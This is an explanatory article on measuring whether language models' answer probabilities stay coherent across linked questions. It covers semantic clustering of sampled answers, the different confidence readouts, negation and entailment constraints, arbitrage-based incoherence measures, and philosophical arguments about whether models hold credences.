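# Do language models' answer probabilities fit together across logically related questions?

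## How sampled answers become probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of the reply. The software running the model picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The pick is usually random, so the same question can produce different answers. To measure the model's uncertainty, researchers ask the question many times and count the answers. If 15 out of 20 replies give the same answer, they estimate the model's probability for that answer at about 0.75.

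Probabilities are *coherent* if a single probability distribution can contain all of them. A person who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8 and the chance of no rain at 0.5 is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1. Philosophers apply this standard to *credences*, which are degrees of belief in propositions on a scale from 0 to 1, and one can also apply it to a language model's probabilities. The test uses *linked questions*, whose answers constrain one another by logic, such as a statement and its negation, or a question and the smaller questions it breaks into. It also requires a *readout*, a way of getting a probability from a model, and the readouts in use do not all measure the same thing.

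### From tokens to meanings

The technical name for a fragment is a token. It is often three or four characters long, and common words have one of their own. Write $x$ for the question and $s$ for a reply with tokens $s_1, s_2$ and so on. The model supplies the probability of each token given the question and everything before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole reply:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},x)$$

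Sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, or to an adjusted version of it. The usual adjustment is to divide the model's raw scores by a number, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, they have 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 0.5. An answer's frequency therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

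Counting identical replies would not be enough, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can stand for the same concept, but they compete for probability as separate strings, so each gets only part of the concept's total. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The model would seem very uncertain if each string were treated as a different answer, but the two that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9.

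Kuhn and colleagues grouped the sampled answers by meaning before counting them. A *semantic cluster* is a group of sampled answers to one question that mean the same thing, and *cluster mass* is the share of the sampled answers, or of their total probability, that falls in one cluster. They introduced this method as part of semantic entropy, a single number that summarizes how widely a question's cluster mass is spread. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then used it to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy was lower for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy computed on the raw strings.

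The sorting uses an old idea from linguistics, that two sentences mean the same thing if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers and used a small language model, trained to recognize implication, to test for it in each direction. Two answers go in the same cluster only if both tests are positive. The question has to be included because "Paris" on its own implies nothing, but as a reply to a question about France's capital it implies that Paris is the capital of France. The procedure takes the samples one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and opens a new cluster when nothing matches. Checked against 300 hand-labelled generations, the implication test was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

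Other researchers use a general-purpose model as a judge for this job. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), the judge reads one reply at a time beside a list of the answers found so far, and either assigns the reply to one of them or writes a new short label. Both methods make mistakes. For example, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) shows that implication models can put answers in different groups when they state the same fact at different lengths.

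### Two formulas for cluster mass

The simpler formula counts. With $M$ sampled answers, of which $|C|$ fall in cluster $C$,

$$\hat P(C\mid x)=\frac{|C|}{M}.$$

The other adds up the probabilities of all the replies that share the meaning:

$$P(C\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}P(s\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},x).$$

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers add up the probabilities of the wordings that appeared in the sample, then divide by the total over all sampled clusters so that the results add to one. They can also count replies, since the share of replies in a cluster approaches the full sum as the sample grows. Counting requires only the replies, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

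Many studies alter the second formula. Long sentences have tiny probabilities because they multiply more numbers, so Farquhar and colleagues replace the product with an average per token, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. The adjusted scores can add up to more than one before the final division, and afterwards they no longer estimate how often the model gives an answer. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of scoring clusters and found that none was best throughout. The plain count has an advantage for testing coherence because it estimates the probability that the next sampled answer will have a given meaning.

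An invented case shows both formulas at work. Someone asks a model 16 times, "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The correct answer is 1869; digging began in 1859. The replies, with made-up probabilities for each wording, are these:

| Wording | Times drawn | Probability of the wording | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 6 | 0.40 | 1869 |
| It opened in 1869. | 3 | 0.16 | 1869 |
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | 2 | 0.10 | 1869 |
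| 17 November 1869 | 1 | 0.04 | 1869 |
| 1859 | 2 | 0.10 | 1859 |
| The canal opened in 1859. | 1 | 0.05 | 1859 |
| 1867 | 1 | 0.03 | 1867 |

Counting gives cluster masses of 12/16, 3/16 and 1/16, or 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. For the second formula, the wordings in the three clusters have total probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.03. These sum to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to wordings that were never sampled. Dividing by 0.88 gives masses of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. The two sets of figures differ because 16 answers is a small sample. If a cluster's true mass is 0.75, an estimate from counting 16 answers has a standard error of about 0.11.

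Grouping the full date in the fourth row of the table with the other 1869 answers is a judgment. The question asks for a year, so the date belongs with them, but a stricter procedure might separate it. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made a model look uncertain about when a television service had launched. Matta and colleagues choose to drop refusals before dividing, so their cluster masses describe what the model answers when it does answer.

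### Token probability and verbalized confidence

A second readout, besides cluster mass, is *token probability*, the probability the model gives to an answer word such as "yes" or "True" as its next output. For the Suez question, one shows the model the proposed answer "1869" and asks for a one-word reply on whether it is correct. Suppose "True" gets 0.90 and "False" 0.06, with the rest on other tokens. Matta and colleagues divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two, which gives 0.94. In multiple-choice tests, researchers do the same with the option letters. This readout needs no repeated sampling, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

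The third readout, *verbalized confidence*, comes from asking the model directly. For example, after the model has answered "1869", a follow-up message tells it to provide the probability that its guess is correct, and it writes "0.95". This number is itself generated text, and Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models favour multiples of five when they state percentages.

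The same model has now given 0.75, 0.94 and 0.95 for the same fact. Real models show such gaps too. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities matched actual accuracy best, followed by sampled answers and then stated percentages. Other studies rank the readouts differently, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of token probability against verbalized confidence can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same. A finding about one readout therefore may not hold for another.

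In one situation two of them do coincide. Ask, "Did the Suez Canal open before 1865?", and require a one-word answer with no reasoning first. The whole reply is now a single token. If the model gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.8, then about three of 16 samples drawn at temperature 1 will be "Yes", and the cluster mass is just a noisy estimate of the token probability. (Variants such as "yes" and "Yes" still have to be merged.)

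The probability of an open-ended answer can't be read from a single token, because no one token covers every wording of an answer such as "1869". Even on multiple-choice questions, the first token can mislead. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written replies of instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, and found that the two matched very poorly.

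Reasoning separates the two readouts in another way. When a model writes out a line of reasoning $r$ before answering, the probability of a final "yes" is an average over all the lines it might have written:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid r,x)$$

Sampling whole replies estimates the left-hand side. The token probability at the end of one reply is only the last factor, for one $r$. Suppose three of 16 lines of reasoning arrive at 1859 and then give "yes" a probability of 0.99, while the other 13 arrive at 1869 and give it 0.01. The cluster mass of "yes" is 0.19, but no reply ends with a probability near that. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) documents a similar shift toward extreme token probabilities in models that handle images as well as text. On 200 mathematical problems, the models' first answers showed some measurable doubt, but after one more round of reasoning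 and answering, the answer tokens had probabilities close to 1. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the reply's first token does not measure the probability of the answer a model reaches after reasoning either.

### Why one question cannot test coherence

The three cluster masses in the Suez example add up to one whatever the model replies, because every sampled answer goes into exactly one cluster and the shares must total 16/16. The other readouts need not add up to one when a model rates each proposed answer separately. Matta and colleagues measured this on 1,500 short factual questions with 16 samples each, using a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family. For each question they added up the confidence in every distinct answer and recorded how far the total was from one. The difference was zero for cluster mass, by construction,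 but averaged 5.1 for verbalized confidence and 4.1 for token probability. Differences that large arise when a model produces half a dozen rival answers and then rates each of them as nearly certain.

The cluster masses for one question are therefore always coherent, so incoherence can appear only between questions. In the Suez example, years before 1865 have a total mass of 0.19. If nine of 16 replies to the linked yes/no question are "yes", then "yes" has a mass of 0.56, and no single distribution over opening years can give both figures. Whether this mismatch also shows that the model's *beliefs* are incoherent depends on sampling faithfulness, the assumption that how often a model gives an answer equals its credence in that answer.

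Coherence is also different from *calibration*, the agreement between probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. A forecaster who gets 700 of 1,000 quiz questions right and gives every answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but her probabilities don't help distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Matta and colleagues use a constant predictor of this kind to argue that calibration should not be the only standard for a model's confidence. Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that in some datasets, when every sampled answer to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time.

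Cluster masses can still be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found good calibration in base models, which are trained only to predict text, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was no longer reliable after instruction tuning or when the model reasoned first. The paper explains the base models' calibration by their training objective. If a base model puts 0.7 on its leading cluster but is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording in that cluster would improve its predictions, and training tends to make improvements that are easy to learn.

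This pressure acts on each question's clusters separately, so it can leave the probabilities for linked questions in conflict. For example, if three quarters of a set of statements are true, a model could give every statement 0.75 and correctly give every negation 0 or 1. It would be calibrated on the statements and on the negations, but incoherent on every pair, because the two probabilities never add up to 1.

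## The constraints that link related questions, and how violations are measured

A statement and its negation can conflict because both concern the same facts. Matta and colleagues extend this idea to any set of questions by using a single set $\Omega$ of *possible worlds*, each a complete way things might be. In some worlds the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and in others it opened in 1859, and each world also settles whether it opened before 1865. Write $A_x(\omega)$ for the correct answer to question $x$ in world $\omega$. A coherent believer divides a total probability of 1 among the worlds, and the credence in an answer $y$ is the probability of all the worlds where $y$ is correct:

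$$c(x,y)=P(\{\omega : A_x(\omega)=y\})$$

Here $y$ is a meaning and not a string, so "1869" and "It opened in 1869" share one credence.

The laws of probability apply even to answers given in separate conversations, because all the questions concern the same worlds. A person who estimates the chance of rain in one conversation and the chance of both rain and cold in another can't coherently give the combination the higher number. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, run their tests both in separate chats and within one chat, and regard coherence within one chat as the weaker hypothesis.

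Sampling has a probability distribution of its own. Write $g(x,y)$ for the probability that the next sampled reply to $x$ has the meaning $y$. The randomness in $g$ comes from the software's random choice of tokens, whereas the uncertainty in $c$ is about which world is the actual one. Cluster mass estimates $g$. To treat it as an estimate of credence as well, one needs the assumption of *sampling faithfulness*:

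$$g(x,y)=c(x,y)\quad\text{for every question and answer, at the temperature used.}$$

Matta and colleagues point out that research on sampled answers usually relies on this assumption without stating it. The assumption could easily be false. For example, a model with a credence of 0.75 in 1869 would maximize its accuracy by answering "1869" every time, which would give that answer a cluster mass of 1 rather than 0.75.

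Token probability and verbalized confidence depend on the model judging its own answers accurately and expressing that judgment correctly, in a "True" token or a written number, but not on sampling faithfulness. Matta and colleagues use $c$ as a standard and test whether any coherent $c$ could have produced the numbers. None of this assumes that a language model really has credences of the kind $c$ describes.

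### What a violation refutes

If the readouts for linked questions break a law of probability, then the model's credences are incoherent, the readout doesn't measure them accurately, or both. The violation alone doesn't show which.

Sampling temperature can make a coherent model fail a consistency test. In an invented example, a question has three possible one-word answers, and the model's credences in them are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At temperature 1, it gives the answers with those probabilities, and when asked whether the first answer is correct, it says "yes" with probability 0.5. At temperature 0.5, the setting Matta and colleagues use, the probabilities of the three answers become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, but "yes" stays at 0.5 because lowering the temperature doesn't change an even split. The two formats now give different probabilities for the first answer, although the model's credences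 have not changed.

Matta and colleagues propose narrowing down the cause by checking whether a readout stays the same when the question or the answer is reworded. If it does and the laws still fail, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. That inference is too strong, because the model in the invented case could respond identically to every rewording and still fail. Stability under rewording rules out only one kind of unfaithful readout. The cause may matter less in practice because, as Matta and colleagues note, either failure makes the numbers unfit for a use that needs coherent probabilities.

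### Negation and entailment

In every world either $A$ or its negation is true, and never both. The two sets of worlds therefore share out the whole probability:

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$$

If "The Suez Canal opened before 1865" has a probability of 0.19, its negation must have a probability of 0.81. A test needs a separate prompt for each statement, since the answer probabilities within one prompt always add up to 1. For the negated prompt, Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which English readers can take as a leading question. They also ask whether the label is Y or Z. When exactly one of the three labels applies, "Y or Z" is equivalent to "not X", so the two must have the same probability.

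One statement *entails* another if the other is true in every world where the first is true. The weaker statement then covers all the same worlds and perhaps more, so

$$P(A)\le P(B)\quad\text{if } A \text{ entails } B.$$

In the Suez example, the cluster masses were 0.19 for 1859, 0.06 for 1867 and 0.75 for 1869. "Before 1865" therefore has probability 0.19, and "before 1868" has probability 0.25. A model would be incoherent if it answered "yes" less often to "before 1868" than to "before 1865", whatever the canal's true date.

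### Conjunctions and subquestions

The probability that two statements are both true follows the product rule:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

The last factor is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is true. If $P(A)=0.7$ and $P(B\mid A)=0.9$, the probability that both are true is 0.63. Multiplying $P(A)$ by $P(B)$ instead is correct only if $A$ and $B$ are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other.

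Without independence, $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ still limit the conjunction:

$$\max(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min(P(A),P(B))$$

The entailment rule sets the upper limit on a conjunction's probability. Because the conjunction entails each part, it can't be more probable than either. The lower limit depends on how often the parts can fail. If $P(A)=0.7$ and $P(B)=0.8$, then $A$ fails with probability 0.3 and $B$ with probability 0.2. The probability that at least one fails is therefore at most 0.5, so the probability that both hold is at least 0.5. Any value from 0.5 to 0.7 is coherent, including 0.65, even though $A$ and $B$ would give 0.56 if they were independent. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, represent these limits geometrically. If the probabilities of "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are the three coordinates of a point,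 the coherent points fill a tetrahedron. Its corners are the four combinations of weather, and each face corresponds to one of the inequalities.

Questions that take two steps need a longer formula. "In which country was the man who led the construction of the Suez Canal born?" contains the subquestion of who he was. For one fixed final answer $y$, the *law of total probability* adds up every way of arriving at it:

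$$c(x,y)=\sum_z P(\text{first answer is } z)\;P(y\text{ is correct}\mid \text{first answer is } z)$$

Suppose a model has these credences, where the final answer is France and Ferdinand de Lesseps is the correct first answer:

| First answer | Credence | Probability of France, given that answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand de Lesseps | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Alois Negrelli | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
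| Louis Linant de Bellefonds | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.72 |

The credence in France for the full question must be 0.72. Linant did not lead the construction, but he was also born in France, so the possibility that he led it adds to the total. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests the full sum with stated probabilities. If the intermediate fact has $K$ possible values, the test uses $1+2K$ separate requests: one for the target, one for each value, and one for the target given each value.

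Matta and colleagues use a shorter formula, which keeps only the correct first answer and takes the highest-scoring final answer on each side of the equation. In the example, it compares 0.72 with 0.63 and reports a deviation of 0.09, although the credences are perfectly coherent. Their entailment test can also flag coherent credences. It requires that the top answer to the full question be no more probable than the top answer to the second subquestion asked once the model has the correct first answer. A model could be 90% sure that Negrelli led the construction, almost certain that he was born in Italy, and unsure where Lesseps was born. It would then coherently give Italy more than 0.8 for the full question, but perhaps no more than 0.5 to any country when asked about Lesseps. For coherent credences, the probability of getting both steps right is always at most the probability of getting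 the second right given the first. In the table, these are 0.63 and 0.90.

### Reversed questions and yes/no versions

"Which planet is seventh from the Sun?" and "What is Uranus's position, counting outward from the Sun?" are converses. Each planet has one position and each position has one planet, so "Uranus" correctly answers the first question exactly when "seventh" correctly answers the second. If "Uranus" has a credence of 0.8, "seventh" must also have a credence of 0.8.

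This equality can fail for two reasons. First, the reversed question may presuppose something the model doubts. For example, a model might assign probability 0.8 to Canberra and 0.2 to Sydney as Australia's capital. The question "Of which country is Canberra the capital?" presupposes that Canberra is a capital, so the model can coherently answer "Australia" every time. For "Australia" to get a probability of 0.8, the question would have to allow the answer "none".

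The other is that the relation may not be one-to-one. *Emma* has one author, but Jane Austen completed six novels. A model that is certain she wrote all six may answer "Name a novel by Jane Austen" with *Emma* only a sixth of the time. The cluster mass of 0.17 doesn't measure doubt, since several answers are correct in the same world and the model picks one. The definition of $c$ above does not cover this case, because Matta and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct meaning. A weaker constraint holds if we assume that the model in effect draws a world according to its credences and then names one of the answers correct there. The probability that it names *Emma* then can't exceed its credence that Austen wrote it, so the mass of *Emma* in the reversed question is at most the mass of "Jane Austen" in the original.

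Yes/no questions avoid the difficulty, because "yes" and "no" to "Did Jane Austen write *Emma*?" both concern the same proposition. They also constrain the answers to open questions. "1869" is the correct answer to the open question about the Suez Canal in exactly the worlds where "yes" is the correct answer to "Did the Suez Canal open in 1869?", so the two answers must have the same probability. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, calls this requirement the "law of one price", a term from economics, and also applies it to changes of language and phrasing. If the yes/no question covers a range of years, the probability of "yes" must equal the sum of the probabilities of the years in that range.

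### Residuals and violation rates

A *residual* is the amount by which a set of answers misses a constraint. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. The two should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.3, so the residual is +0.3. The table compares this pair with four others, using measures explained below.

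| $P(A)$ | $P(\text{not }A)$ | Residual | Log-odds residual | Both on same side of 0.5? | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +1.25 | yes | 0.150 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.25 | yes | 0.150 |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | +0.03 | +0.12 | yes | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.95 | no | 0.015 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

The signed average of the residuals measures bias. For negation pairs, a positive average means the model gives "yes" too much probability overall. But opposite errors cancel, so the signed average of the top two rows is zero. The average absolute residual for those rows is 0.30, which measures the size of the errors but not their direction. Li and colleagues therefore report both averages.

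The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and for a coherent negation pair the two log-odds sum to 0. An error of a given size counts for more near 0 or 1. For example, the pairs 0.52 and 0.51, and 0.98 and 0.05, both sum to 1.03, but their log-odds sum to 0.12 and 0.95. For two-step questions, Potash subtracts the log-odds of the sum over first answers from the log-odds of the direct answer. He notes that this treats a move from 1% to 2% as seriously as one from 33% to 50%. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so both Potash and Li and colleagues raise probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower those above 0.99 to 0.99. The scale works poorly for probabilities estimated by counting sampled answers. With 16 samples, a single reply can change the estimate from 0 to 0.06, which moves the log-odds by 1.9 even after this adjustment.

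A *violation rate* is the share of cases in which a constraint fails, often by more than some margin. For negation pairs, Li and colleagues also count how often both probabilities are on the same side of 0.5. In those cases, a program that accepts every claim above 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. This count ignores how far the pair's sum is from 1, so 0.52 and 0.51 count as a violation while 0.98 and 0.05 do not, although both pairs sum to 1.03.

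Chance alone produces residuals in sampled answers. If a coherent model says "yes" to a statement with probability 0.75 and to its negation with probability 0.25, sampling each question 16 times gives an average absolute residual of about 0.12. Entailment checks are even more sensitive to noise. If two linked answers both have a true probability of 0.75, estimates from 16 samples will fall in the order that entailment forbids about 42% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how large a violation noise alone would create. Li and colleagues ask every question twice and use the differences to estimate a *noise floor*, the average violation that a coherent system with the same fluctuations would show.

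Potash asks some items in three wordings. Residuals of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 for one item suggest instability, whereas +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4 suggest a real inconsistency of about 0.3. Over $n$ items, with $\bar r_i$ the average residual of item $i$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings, he estimates the persistent part as

$$\sqrt{\max\Big(0,\;\frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\Big)}$$

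The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings.

### Arbitrage profit

Each residual tests one constraint, so a list of residuals can miss some of the many constraints on a large set of linked questions. A theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 covers all of them at once. It treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives $A$ a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ is true and nothing otherwise. A *Dutch book* is a set of such bets on which one side loses money in every possible world. De Finetti's theorem says that the probabilities of a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

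Under the theorem, prices allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independent proofs in 1955 that coherent prices never allow one. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a set of answers that passes this test can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. Nobody has to place a bet, since the prices serve only to measure the conflict.

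Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest sure gain, which they apply to forecasts of stock returns. List the events as $E_1,\dots,E_n$ with stated probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Sort the worlds into groups that agree on every listed event, and call these groups *atoms*. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ is true in atom $j$, and 0 if it is false. A bettor who places a stake $b_i$ on event $i$ pays $b_ip_i$ and receives $b_i$ if the event is true. A negative stake means selling the ticket. The *arbitrage profit* is

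$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's gain in atom $j$, the minimum over atoms is the worst-case gain, and the maximum over stakes is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee. Total stakes must be limited because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear programme, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.

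For $P(A)=0.7$ and $P(\text{not }A)=0.6$, there are two atoms, one where $A$ is true and one where it is false. The bettor sells half a ticket on each statement and collects $0.35+0.30=0.65$. Exactly one statement is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 in either case and keeps 0.15.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. Here the two probabilities must fall by 0.3 in total. The largest change is smallest when each falls by 0.15, which gives 0.55 for $A$ and 0.45 for its negation. The arbitrage profit is therefore 0.15, and no other bets guarantee more.

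Suppose that moving each price by at most $d$ would make all of them coherent. The first half of the general proof shows that no set of bets can then guarantee a gain of more than $d$ per unit staked. At the coherent prices, every bet has an average gain of zero under the distribution those prices come from. At the stated prices, the bettor gains at most $d$ more per unit staked, so the average gain is at most $d$, and a guaranteed gain can't exceed the average. The other half uses the minimax theorem to exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum, and shows that some set of bets guarantees a gain of $d$. Dragonevskiy gives a similar proof and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

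The profit a bettor can make from a violation also depends on how many questions it involves. In a case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return and 0.8167 to the combined range. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334, but the bettor has to spread the stake over three tickets, so the profit is 0.0111. The same gap in a negation pair would give 0.0167, because the stake is spread over two tickets.

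Cluster masses can also serve as prices. In the Suez example, 1869 had a mass of 0.75 in the open question, and "yes" had a mass of 0.56 when the question was whether the canal opened before 1865. At most one of these answers can be true. A bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects about 0.66 and pays out at most 0.50, for a sure gain of about 0.16. This gain measures incoherence in the model's answers and, under sampling faithfulness, in its credences as well.

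The nearest consistent values depend on how distance is defined. Hess and Levine also study the sum of squared changes and the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that penalizes changes to extreme probabilities more heavily. For stated values of 0.99 and 0.21, the arbitrage measure and the squared distance both correct 0.99 to 0.89, while the divergence corrects it to about 0.95. Conditional probabilities, such as those in the table about Lesseps, need an extended method because "France, given Negrelli" is not an event that is either true or false in each world. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) handles them by finding the smallest adjustments to the stated conditional probabilities that make the set consistent.

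### More questions, and dogmatic answers

Arbitrage profit never falls when a researcher adds questions to a set, because the bettor can keep the old bets and put nothing on the new events. If a model gives $A$ a probability of 0.7 and answers no other question, the profit is zero. If it also gives 0.6 to "not $A$", the profit is 0.15. If it then gives 0.8 to "$A$ and $B$", the profit rises to 0.20, because "$A$ and $B$" and "not $A$" cannot both be true, yet their probabilities total 1.4. Profits are therefore comparable between two models only if both answered the same questions. An average residual, by contrast, falls when the researcher adds easy pairs that the model gets right.

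The complete check can also require a lot of computation, because each new event can double the number of atoms. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether an arbitrary set of logically linked claims is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. He limits the bettor to small groups of linked claims, such as pairs for negation and triples for conjunction. These restricted bets can miss a conflict that only appears when more claims are considered together, but their profit never exceeds the full profit.

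A model can get a perfect score without knowing the answer or being reasonably uncertain about it. Suppose a model answers "1859" in every sample, always says "yes" to an opening before 1865 and always says "no" to an opening after 1865. These answers are all wrong, but the arbitrage profit is zero because the model has put all its probability on one possible world. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy found a similar problem in the token probabilities of a model with 7 billion parameters, where near-zero incoherence coincided with near-maximal confidence on most questions.

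A model's certain answers are coherent only if they can all be true together. If it gives six mutually exclusive answers a probability of 1.0 each, a bettor who sells it a sixth of a ticket on each answer collects 1, pays out at most 0.17, and is sure to gain at least 0.83. Questions test coherence better when the correct probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. Potash selects items for which the correct probabilities of the target and the intermediate facts lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because coherence would otherwise be trivial.

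## Whether a language model's answers should be coherent at all

The laws of probability apply to credences, and a language model may not have any. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being *irrational* from being *arational*. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because norms of belief don't apply to it. Failing a coherence test is a fault in a language model only if norms of belief apply to the model.

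### Predicting text and aiming at truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model's answers should be coherent depends on how it was trained. They hold that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is a head chef. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's internal states work as they should if they improve those predictions, even if they misrepresent the world. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs. They add that the text contradicts itself, so a model that has learned it well might give both a statement and its negation a probability above 0.5.

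Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar argument. They point out that evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many domains because it helps them. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a pretrained model may represent the world accurately, but they require truth to be the representation's purpose. The comparison with evolution challenges that requirement, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model's answers should cohere, because the model could represent one consistent world and still reproduce contradictory text about it.

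Later training often rewards truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think that this can turn internal states into beliefs, though they concede that human raters reward the answers the raters believe are true. They apply an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which measures inaccuracy by the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a model gives $A$ a credence of 0.7 and "not $A$" a credence of 0.6. Its score is 0.45 if $A$ is true and 0.65 if $A$ is false. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.405 and 0.605, so it is closer to the truth in either case. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case, and no coherent set has such an alternative, so anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

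Even in a model tuned for truthfulness, contradictory answers are hard to interpret, because they could come from a failure of rationality or from successful learning of contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating the two by training models from scratch on partly artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that the probabilities in such models appear to follow the amount of contradiction in the text, and take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect. This is weak evidence, because a pure text predictor would show the same pattern.

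### Whether grouping by meaning yields credences

A model's output probabilities belong to tokens, while a credence belongs to a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and then answer it by asking the model, "Is it the case that $p$?" Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all replies that assent, in whatever words, and $ds(p)$ the total for all replies that dissent. The model's credence in $p$ is then

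$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "indeed" with 0.1 and "no" with 0.2, and refuses to answer with 0.2. Its credence is the total probability of the answers that mean "yes", divided by the probability that it doesn't refuse, which gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula doesn't require the credences in $p$ and "not $p$" to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that sum as a requirement of rationality, not as part of what a credence is, so on their account a model can fail a negation test and still have credences.

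Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, construct the same formula for one-word replies and reject it, mainly because of replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the proposition without plainly affirming or denying it. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies, arguing that they partly describe the model's own state. But if "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "probably not" 0.6, excluding "probably not" gives a credence of 0.75, although most replies lean towards "no". Counting "probably not" as "no" lowers the credence to 0.3 but ignores the hedge. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a reply with the degree of confidence that the reply expresses.

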